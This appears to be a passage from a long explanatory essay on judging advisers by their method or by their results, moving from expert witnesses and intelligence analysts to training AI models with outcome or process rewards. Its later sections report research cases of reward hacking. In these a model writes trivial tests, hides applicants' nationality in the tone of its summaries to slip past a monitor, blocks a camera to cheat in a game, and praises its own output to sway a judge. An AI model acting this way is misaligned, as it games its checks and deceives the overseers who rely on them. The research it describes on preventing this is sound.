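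Expert witnesses are in a similar position because a court relies on their evidence. The American Bar Association's commentary on its model rules for lawyers notes that in most jurisdictions the common law prohibits paying an expert witness a contingent fee. Yet American lawyers often work for a share of what their client wins. Judges and jurors know that a lawyer argues for one side and can discount the argument, but an expert is supposed to give the same opinion whoever pays.

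It would be hard to pay such a witness for accuracy. Often no later event shows whether an engineer was right about why a bridge collapsed. The verdict can't be the test, because the engineer's evidence is meant to influence it. Unlike the mayor, who deducted her weather forecaster's stake from the forecaster's pay, a juror can't adjust the expert's pay and can only guess how far to discount the evidence.

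Even where bonuses for success are banned, advisers still hope to be hired again. Companies can replace a difficult auditor, and lawyers tend to call experts whose evidence has helped them before. The oversight board therefore also inspects some audits to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. An auditor can fail this inspection even if the accounts are correct.

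## Intelligence analysts judged on method or on accuracy

American intelligence agencies, like the auditors' oversight board, inspect both a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. Their analysts write reports for officials on questions such as whether a government will fall or a country is building nuclear weapons. Analysts earn a salary, so they are rewarded for good work through ratings and promotions rather than fees for correct forecasts. According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), agencies often hold analysts accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate, because they assume the procedures will lead to accuracy.

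### The standards and the ratings

The agencies failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring common standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The revised text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also contains nine "tradecraft standards", under which a report should:

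1. describe the quality of its sources;
2. explain how uncertain its main judgements are;
3. separate evidence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements;
4. consider alternative explanations;
5. show why the subject matters to its readers;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain any change from earlier judgements;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use charts, maps and other visual material where they help.

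Analysts who express a probability in words must use a fixed vocabulary. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Under the eighth standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

Riehle's *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025) describes how ODNI's evaluators grade a random sample of reports each year, scoring each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Two graders score a report separately and then agree on a grade, which a third reviews. The evaluators normally leave out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to determine, so the grade depends almost entirely on method.

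The Defense Intelligence Agency runs a similar programme, with graders from a different division than the one that wrote the report. The agency publishes the scores internally, and only as totals, to show where analysts need more training. A bad grade therefore doesn't directly harm the report's author. Analysts have more at stake when their own supervisors assess how well they follow the agency's guidelines.

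### Whether raters agree

Paying for process requires judges who would give the same report roughly the same grade. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested this with a slightly simplified version of the official rating scale. They had 41 postgraduate students rate 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students per report. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The students' scores also correlated at only 0.29 with ratings by more experienced people who knew the problems well.

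In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes practising in small groups. Agreement rose to 0.61, and so did the correlation with the experienced raters. But the researchers had chosen reports on which the first students agreed least, so some improvement was likely by chance. The agreement figure also came from only ten reports, and its margin of error ran from below zero to 0.89.

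A larger test at the University of Melbourne, published in 2019, gave firmer figures. Fifteen people with experience marking essays practised together, then each rated the same 64 reports. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which is poor, but it rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. None of the raters were intelligence professionals, who have more training but also have to grade reports on harder problems.

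The Melbourne raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. A report could earn marks for putting evidence and judgements under separate headings, even if it separated them badly. One rater pointed out that a report that gave a probability without explaining it could score higher than one that explained it wrongly. An analyst who wanted a high grade would therefore add headings and leave out doubtful explanations. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), supporters and many critics of the standards agree that the standards raise the minimum quality of analysis, even if they don't improve the best work.

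### Attempts to check accuracy

Agencies have also tried to find out how often they were right. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. It classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The committee had also completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, but a score based on written forecasts doesn't count a failure to ask the right question. The reviewers admitted that they had worded some judgements vaguely enough to allow themselves a wide margin of error.

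The CIA began similar reviews in the 1950s. Abbot Smith, a senior official, tried to calculate the share of correct judgements and concluded that it was impossible. Later reviewers had more success, but vague wording remained a problem. Riehle cites a study of Canadian analysts by Mandel and Barnes. The analysts wrongly predicted that an event would not happen in 5% of cases, and wrongly predicted that one would happen in 7%. Only 80% of their forecasts were clear enough to score.

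Researchers can score a vague forecast by asking readers what probability they take it to mean. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* applied a method for imprecisely worded forecasts to ten unclassified reports and found that events happened more often when the reports had expressed more certainty. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared readers' interpretations of 41 reports with prices on the intelligence agencies' own prediction market and found the market more accurate. The readers were experienced analysts but knew less about the subjects than the reports' writers did, so their misreadings may have lowered the reports' scores. A published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argues that the evidence doesn't yet show that the market is more accurate.

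### The IARPA tournaments

The agencies' research arm, IARPA, avoided vague wording by asking for numerical probabilities. From 2011 to 2015 it sponsored a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. Five research teams recruited forecasters and competed to find the best ways of obtaining and combining their probabilities. The questions covered politics, economics and security, and the organisers could check each answer within weeks or months. Forecasters could update their probabilities while a question was open, and the organisers scored them with Brier's rule.

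The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others. It had more than 9,000 participants, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project trained forecasters, put some of them in teams and gave more weight to those with good records. Because every forecast was scored, the project could test which of these methods worked.

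The tournament measured only part of an analyst's job. IARPA supplied the questions, but an analyst may have to notice that something like the Berlin blockade is possible before anyone asks about it. Many intelligence questions also take years to settle or never get a clear answer.

### Whether good reasoning means good forecasts

*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls the agencies' reliance on process standards a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow them will be more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers urged the agencies to test this by comparing supervisors' ratings with later events. The closest public test uses data from the tournament, where many forecasters wrote a short explanation of each forecast.

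In the last season, other forecasters rated some of these explanations from 1 to 5 without seeing the probabilities that went with them. They used a checklist from the project's training, which included looking for comparable past cases and considering other points of view. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared 58,104 of these ratings with the accuracy of the forecasts. For single forecasts, the correlation was only 0.07. For 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations each, the correlation between their average rating and their accuracy over the season was 0.40.

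Luck explains much of the difference. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of many independent events a 70% chance, while another knows nothing and always says 50%. The first forecaster has the better Brier score 70% of the time after one event, 77% after 20 and 98% after 100. So even a perfect judge of reasoning would do badly at predicting the score of a single forecast.

But the judges also gave much higher ratings to longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. The correlation between the rating and the square root of the number of words was 0.62. The judges hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was one of the clearest signs of a bad forecast. They were better at spotting weak explanations than at telling good ones from excellent ones. In the middle and top thirds of the ratings, higher ratings didn't correspond to more accurate forecasts.

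In another study, with different forecasters and questions, raters judged how helpful explanations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.33 with each forecaster's overall accuracy. Ratings of method therefore provide some information about accuracy, but how much depends on the raters and what the organisers ask them to look for.

Karvetski and colleagues also had a language model check each explanation for 60 patterns, such as use of statistics or oversimplification. They weighted each pattern using the accuracy of earlier forecasts. On the explanations that people had rated, the resulting score correlated at 0.23 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.50 with the accuracy of forecasters.

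Forecasters' past accuracy was still the best guide to their future accuracy. In a separate comparison across seasons, accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the previous season's accuracy and at 0.55 with the language model's score. But a new analyst has no track record, so a manager may have only the written reasoning to go on. The forecasters' explanations were much shorter than intelligence reports, averaging about 130 words in the rated sample, so the results don't directly test the ratings under Directive 203.

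### Blame after a failure

Agencies that don't regularly measure their accuracy get feedback on it mainly after a disaster. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which critics blame an agency first for missing a threat and later for raising a false alarm. Each time, the agency changes how much evidence it needs before it issues a warning. For example, critics accused the agencies of failing to connect the evidence before the September 2001 attacks, and of reading too much into the evidence before the Iraq war.

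Suppose an agency gives each country a score for signs of instability. Stable countries average 0 and unstable ones 1.5, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the agency issues a warning for any score above 0.5, it catches 84% of unstable countries and gives false alarms for 31% of stable ones. If critics complain about the false alarms and the agency raises the threshold to 1.5, false alarms fall to 7% of stable countries, but it catches only half of the unstable ones. Critics will want the lower threshold back after the next crisis it fails to warn about.

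Neither change makes the agency better at telling the two groups apart. If better analysis raised the average score of unstable countries to 2, the original threshold would catch 93% of them without adding false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies can find such improvements only by scoring many forecasts over time. The choice of threshold would still depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, and they would leave that judgment to elected officials.

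Occasional blame also gives analysts a reason to be vague. Tetlock and Mellers invent a forecast that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its current policy but that a new leadership raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts". Its author could claim to have been right whatever happened. A warning can also look wrong because it helped prevent the event. Riehle reports that the Estonian general Martin Herem told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job. If the chief warned of a war and Estonia's preparations deterred it, critics would call the warning a false alarm.

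### Answering for method or for results

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each approach. Analysts who answer for results may be blamed for events they couldn't have foreseen, so they may copy one another's forecasts for safety. People judged on results can also manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who got bonuses only if profits rose each year, changed the timing of shipments and paid some bills early to produce steady growth. An analyst could similarly raise an accuracy score by forecasting more easy questions.

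Analysts judged on method may spend their time trying to look rigorous. They also have less reason to try a useful technique that isn't in the guidelines. Dissenters may suffer too, if a manager who dislikes their conclusion can call their method deficient. A good accuracy record would give them some protection.

Early experiments favoured judging people on method. In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared people who expected to explain how they made probability judgements with people who expected to be evaluated only on the results. Expecting to explain the method improved calibration, meaning events people called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, but expecting to be evaluated only on results brought no similar benefit.

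Bart de Langhe and two colleagues found in 2011 that this advantage depended on the task. In three experiments, people learned to predict an outcome from several clues. When each clue added a fixed amount to the outcome, as each extra room might add to a house's price, people who had to justify their method did better than those who were judged on their results. The advantage disappeared when the effect of one clue depended on another. Having to justify a method helped people analyse the clues one at a time, but it didn't improve their memory for similar past cases, which they needed for the harder task.

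Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, reached a different conclusion in a 2017 study of tournament forecasters. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their method, their accuracy, both or neither over ten months. All three accountable groups were more accurate than the fourth. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for method, and their lead grew over time.

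But the people judged on method wrote explanations that were more useful to others. Reading these explanations made forecasters outside the groups more accurate. People judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on method, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on accuracy. This matters to intelligence agencies because an analyst's report has to inform readers who may know things the analyst doesn't.

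The length of the tournament may help explain why accountability for results worked better there than in earlier experiments. Forecasters had months to learn from their mistakes and answered many questions, so luck could average out. An analyst who makes one important forecast every few years has neither advantage.

### Judges who know the result

People who judge method often let the result influence them, which psychologists call outcome bias. In experiments from 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor recommends a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add years to his life, but kills 8% of patients. Students thought less of the doctor's reasoning if they read that the patient had died, even though they knew everything the doctor had known. Those the researchers asked said the result shouldn't affect their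 ratings, but it did.

A 2023 online replication with nearly 700 people also found outcome bias. Studies of sport have found it too. In 2019 Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page compared football shots that hit the goalpost and went in with similar shots that hit it and stayed out. The difference is almost entirely luck, but the players who scored got better ratings and more favourable decisions from their managers. Lars Lefgren and colleagues found that basketball coaches changed their line-ups more often after narrow defeats than after narrow wins, although such close results are weak evidence of whether a line-up is good.

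It can be reasonable to judge an advisor by results, because a bad result is useful evidence when the judge can't see everything the advisor did. This is the informativeness principle. It didn't apply in Baron and Hershey's study, where the students had all the information the doctor had. An employer who wants to take account of results can give them a weight that everyone knows, but if judges also mark down the method after bad luck, the result is counted twice.

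Outcome bias also removes one of the main attractions of process pay, its protection against bad luck. Suppose an analyst has a 70% chance of being right, and a judge gives the same report 80 out of 100 if it proves right and 50 if it proves wrong. The analyst's rating then varies by 30 points because of luck. A safer conclusion with a 95% chance of being right would raise the expected rating from 71 to 78.5, even if readers learned much less from it.

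### Yes-men

An analyst can also earn a good rating by agreeing with the supervisor. In 1993 Canice Prendergast published a model of "yes-men" in which a firm can't check a worker's findings directly. The firm compares them with his manager's opinion instead, and the worker has some idea of what that opinion is.

For example, suppose an analyst's research suggests that a country has 120 missiles, but he has heard that his supervisor thinks it has 60. She will rate him by how close his figure is to her own, separate estimate. Assume that his research, her estimate and the rumour about her estimate all contain independent errors of the same typical size, and that neither of them had any other idea of the number. His research can differ from her estimate because of his error or hers, while the rumour can differ from it only because of its own error. The rumour therefore deserves twice the weight,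 and his best report is

(1/3) × 120 + (2/3) × 60 = 80.

If her own estimate really is 60 and she takes his report at face value, she will average the two figures and conclude that the country has 70 missiles. An honest report would have led her to 90. She will also think that they agree more than they do. In general, the weight he puts on his own research is

h / (a + s + h),

where a, s and h are the variances of the errors in his research, her estimate and the rumour. If he knows exactly what she thinks, h is zero and he simply repeats her opinion.

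The rating still gives him a reason to do the research, because relying on the rumour alone would make the expected squared gap between his report and her estimate 50% larger. Prendergast concluded that stronger rewards for agreement bring more effort but less honesty. An employer may therefore prefer weak incentives.

Christian Ewerhart and Patrick Schmitz argued in 2000 that a better contract can avoid this trade-off. In the missile example, the supervisor could ask the analyst for both what he found and what he heard about her opinion. She would work out the 80 from those two numbers herself, rate him by how close it was to her own estimate, and use his 120 to make her decision. He would then gain nothing by changing his finding. But she would need to know how reliable each number was, and he would have to be willing to tell her what he had heard about her opinion.

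Analysts often know what their superiors want. Before the Iraq war, an American official who had met the informant known as Curve Ball warned the CIA that he might not be credible. Marcoci and colleagues quote a senior CIA official's reply that the war would go ahead whether or not Curve Ball's story was true. The CIA official still asked for a sentence or two of warning, but someone who received that message would know that a more serious objection was unlikely to be welcome.

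### Better judging

The simplest protection against outcome bias is to grade a report before anyone knows the result. Official reviews under Directive 203 take place after publication, so graders may already know what happened. An agency could have them record a grade when an analyst submits a report. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that judges who already know the result are less biased if they are asked to explain how the opposite could have happened. Telling them to ignore the result probably isn't enough, since Baron and Hershey's students were swayed by it even though they thought they should ignore it.

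To discourage yes-men, the supervisor can keep her opinion to herself until the analyst has reported, or someone else can do the grading. The Defense Intelligence Agency chooses graders from another division, which helps, although they may know less about the subject. Using them helps less if everyone in the agency already shares a view.

Using several judges reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If one judge has a reliability of R, the average of n independent judges has a reliability of about

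nR / (1 + (n − 1)R).

With R = 0.37, this gives just over 0.6 for three judges and 0.9 for fifteen, close to the Melbourne test's results. The judges should record their scores before they talk to each other, or the most senior or confident one may sway the rest.

Averaging judges' scores doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose the true quality of reports has a variance of 1. Each judge's score adds a shared preference for long reports, with a variance of 0.5, and an individual error, with a variance of 1.5, both unrelated to quality. One judge's score has a correlation of 0.58 with true quality, and the average of three judges has a correlation of 0.71. The average of a thousand judges would still only reach 0.82. The averages from two panels of that size would agree almost perfectly, so a test of agreement between them would not reveal the shared preference.

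An agency can find shared mistakes by sometimes comparing reports' grades with what happened. It could choose only a random sample of forecasts, ask the analysts for numerical probabilities, and later check whether the reports with higher grades were more accurate. Comparing forecasts on the same question would stop analysts from improving their scores by choosing easy questions. If long reports got high grades without being more accurate, the agency could tell graders to give less credit for length.

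Karvetski and colleagues similarly used past accuracy to set the weights for their language model's scores. The same weights also worked without adjustment on the second set of forecasters, with correlations of 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. But the people who wrote these explanations weren't trying to score well with the model. If promotions depended on the score, analysts would learn to imitate the patterns that raise it, and the agency would have to keep checking whether those patterns still correlated with accuracy.

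## AI systems trained on results or on judged plans

Intelligence agencies rate reports in the hope that analysts will respond to the ratings. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning use ratings to alter the model itself. A training program repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a task.
2. A checker or judge scores each attempt.
3. The program compares each score with the average for that task.
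4. The program adjusts the numbers inside the model so that it becomes more likely to write the above-average attempts again and less likely to write the others.

Suppose a model writes eight plans for the baker's second shop, and two score 1 while six score 0. The average is 0.25, so the two good plans are 0.75 above it and the rest are 0.25 below. GRPO, a widely used method, divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.43 here, and applies the same adjustment to every word of a plan. If one of the good plans included a pointless survey, the model becomes more likely to propose that survey. Pointless surveys will also appear in failed plans, so the effect should average out over many tasks, but that takes a lot of data.

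Under outcome supervision, the score might come from running a program's tests or checking whether an agent bought the right item from a website. Process supervision needs a judge. People are too slow to judge millions of attempts, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them.

### Checking steps in mathematics

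In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued that developers should supervise an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. People can judge the reasoning behind a policy decision or a long-range forecast long before anyone knows the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) cites Stuhlmüller and Byun for the concern that training on outcomes may produce strategies that people find hard to understand.

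Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on school maths problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, the first model made a mistake along the way in 19.8% and the second in 11.4%. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The gap shrank when the researchers rewarded a model using scores from a reward model trained only on final answers. Mistakes then fell to 5.5%, not far from the 3.8% they achieved with judgements of each step.

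A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model trained on these labels learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so ten steps at 0.98 each would score 0.82. When the reward model picked the best of many solutions to each of 500 competition problems, 78.2% of its picks were correct. On recent science and maths exams, where it picked from 100 solutions to each question, 72.9% were correct, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

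The two reward models learned from different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their results therefore show which kind of feedback produces a better reward model, but not how a model would behave if it were trained to score well on it.

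Later work made human step labels look less necessary. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had taught to reason mainly by rewarding correct final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-checker trained in a similar way. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Only that prediction affects its reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. An older model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5.

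The explanation is that checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome. Fan and colleagues prove that the model's written reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the model's errors − uncertainty that remains once the steps are known.

Suppose the outcome is a coin toss before the model reasons, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model then predicts it with a 5% error rate, which leaves 0.29 bits. In mathematics, the correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome. If knowing whether the steps are correct leaves only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps. When an agent searches the web, good steps often fail, so 0.6 bits might remain, and the minimum would fall to 0.11 bits. The experiments fit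 this pattern. On agent tasks, the same small model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, and a larger model became worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

### MONA

Judging each step doesn't stop a model from gaming the final result if rewards for that result also flow back to earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. A model can therefore learn to take a step now because it makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that breaks this connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation s, the two methods reinforce the step a that maximises

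ordinary training: reward(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: reward(s, a) + approval(s, a).

An overseer sets the approval by estimating how much the step will help later, without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones whose early steps look useful to the overseer.

MONA targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues call reward hacking multi-step when it requires at least two steps. They built three environments where this was possible and compared ordinary training with MONA, using the same rewards and judges for both in each comparison.

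In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. A judge model scores the tests for correctness but ignores whether they cover the whole problem. This score counts a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passes. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the thorough tests receive a reward of 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and the trivial ones receive 1.09. Under MONA, both receive 0.09, so training doesn't push the model toward trivial tests.

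After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in every test, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers told both models to act as bad programmers. They did this because Gemini was already too good at these problems to improve much.

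In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In the invented data, an applicant's finances indicate the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality always does. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

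The model exceeded this limit under ordinary training, although a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never found any. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the data labelled for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance collapsed. Under MONA the model stayed near 0.4, and the swap made no difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still taught the model to hide the information in its tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so a model may learn to conceal its reasoning even without a penalty for stating it.

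The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a small grid. An agent earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original data for a version with a neural network. Ordinary training ended with the agent cheating in 91.5% of games, while MONA ended with no cheating and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that cheated every time at the start of training.

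The overseer in this game was unusually good, because the researchers calculated its approval from a player that already behaved perfectly. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent failed more often. Crediting each action with rewards from the next few steps helped the agent complete the task, but extending this to many steps made it cheat again.

### The price of foresight from a judge

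A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This is an advantage when the extra reward comes from cheating, as in the programming tests, but an overseer may also reject good strategies that seem surprising. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

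They also prove that how well MONA performs depends on the overseer's foresight. If approval equals the reward that the best possible player would go on to earn, MONA finds the best strategy. If it equals what a particular expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert. But an overseer with that much foresight might be able to choose the steps without help. The method is useful only where judging a step is easier than thinking of it, which is plausible for many plans but not guaranteed.

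Using results to improve the overseer's approval can undo the protection. In the loan environment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based approval of the summary on how successful that decision was. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, this time to influence the frozen copy. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

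Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple models trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, though it does show how much MONA relies on good approval.

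MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still agree with whatever its user believes, like Prendergast's yes-men. Models can also exploit a judge's biases. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model to predict what a computer environment will return after an action. The model could raise its score from a judge by praising its own prediction, without improving the prediction. The developers made part of the reward depend on a rule-based check of correctness, which the judge's biases can't affect. A plan for a new shop has no correct answer to check. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that adding more judges or criteria isn't automatically safer either, because each addition gives the model something else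 to exploit.

The developer therefore has to choose the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making it the largest unit the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a system writes plans for people to carry out, the developer could treat the whole plan as one step and have a judge approve it before anyone acts. The system would then gain nothing from arranging later events, but it could still gain from a plan that misled the judge.

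Removing the reward for long-term scheming doesn't guarantee that a model won't scheme. Richard Ngo, a researcher who criticised short-sighted training in 2020, warned that a model might learn to pursue goals of its own while it carries out a task. MONA changes what training rewards, but a model could still acquire such goals from another part of its training.

### When process rewards preserve the best result

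Where final results are hard to game, a developer may want process rewards simply as a faster way to reach good ones. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give the exact condition for this to be safe. After any history h of actions and observations, every action that is best for the total process reward must also be among the best for the final outcome:

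best actions for process reward(h) ⊆ best actions for outcome(h).

Suppose a model can answer a question now, with a 70% chance of being right, or run a search first, which raises the chance to 90%. A correct answer is worth 1 without the search but only 0.7 with it, because the search uses resources. Answering now is then worth 0.70 on average, and searching first is worth 0.63. If a judge adds 0.05 for a sensible search, answering now is still better. If the judge adds 0.10, searching is worth 0.73 and the model learns to search too much, even though the judge was right that the search was sensible.

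A method that goes back to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues avoids this. The developer adds each change in an estimate of progress to the model's reward, then subtracts the latest estimate when the model answers. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and the search raises it to 0.8, the model gains 0.3 for searching and loses 0.8 when it answers. If it answers at once, it loses 0.5. The total adjustment is −0.5 either way, so it doesn't change which choice is best.

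Wu and colleagues tested their condition on a task in which a model chooses which tools to consult, and when to stop, before guessing a hidden answer. They could calculate the best strategy for this small planning problem. Models trained on outcomes made different decisions from models trained on process rewards, and bringing the process rewards closer to meeting the condition shifted the decisions accordingly.

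However, the condition protects the outcome the developer measures, which may not be the one the developer wants. In Camera Dropbox, the agent gets the highest measured reward by blocking the camera, so process rewards that satisfied the condition would teach it to do that.

### Learning from the end of a long chain

Training on final results becomes harder as the number of steps grows, because the program has to work out which steps were responsible. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses this problem for both factories and AI reasoning. A good early step and a poor one often lead to similar situations later on, so the final result contains less and less information about which one the model took. If each later step preserves a fraction η of the signal, n final results can be used to evaluate steps up to roughly

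ln(n × signal strength) / ln(1/η)

steps from the end. With η = 0.85, a signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 results, this is 47 steps. Ten times as many results would add only 14. Repeating attempts from the same point has limited value too. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them provides no more information than ten independent attempts.

The remedy is to check intermediate steps, at even intervals if the signal fades at a constant rate. How fast it fades depends on the task. A clumsy sentence early in a plan may not affect the final result, but if the baker signs a ten-year lease on the wrong street, the lease will still affect her profits however many good decisions follow.

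*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) seems to contradict this. It shows that when the data cover the relevant situations well, learning from final results requires more data than learning from judged steps by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, such as its square. Emadi explains that long reasoning chains fail this condition because the data needed for good coverage grow exponentially with length. Two choices at each of 20 steps already produce more than a million possible paths.

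*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that judging each step of an n-step chain, rather than only the result, reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. A reduction of this size is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem and could still matter a great deal in practice. But a person who judges all 20 steps of each example makes about three times as many judgements in total as one who judges only results. Process supervision is then cheaper only if examples are expensive to produce or final results are expensive to check.

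### From mathematics to plans

These results don't all apply equally to plans. Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. studied only maths and science questions with known answers, and Emadi's experiments used simulated chains and school maths. The MONA environments involve sequences of actions, but two have only two steps and the third is a game.

*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks closer to planning. Its agents do household chores in a text game, shop on a simulated website and search for answers to questions. The final result determines whether training reinforces or discourages an attempt, and process information determines only how the credit is divided among the steps. For instance, if equal credit would give each of the four steps in a successful attempt 0.8, the new method might give them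 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, which have the same average.

The process information comes from the model itself. The program gives the model hints drawn from other, successful attempts at the same task and measures how much more likely each action becomes. Over nine combinations of model and task, this method improved on GRPO by an average of 10.6%. With one small model, success at household chores rose from 74.2% to 86.3%. The same model trained on the hints alone succeeded 28.1% of the time.

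This is good evidence that process information can help an agent learn from results. But the method offers none of MONA's protection, because the credit always has the same sign as the final result. If the agent had found a way to pass the shopping website's success check without completing the task, training would still have reinforced that behavior. None of these experiments trained a model to write plans for people to carry out over months, the setting where results are slowest and a judge's foresight would matter most.

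### A language model paid for accuracy

A developer can also train a model by rewarding it for accurate forecasts. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on about 110,000 forecasting questions with known answers, rewarding it for a low Brier penalty. On questions kept back for testing, the average of seven of its forecasts had a penalty of 0.193, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. This roughly matched OpenAI's much larger o1 model, and the small model's probabilities were better calibrated. OpenAI has since replaced o1 several times, so matching it no longer makes a model a leading forecaster.

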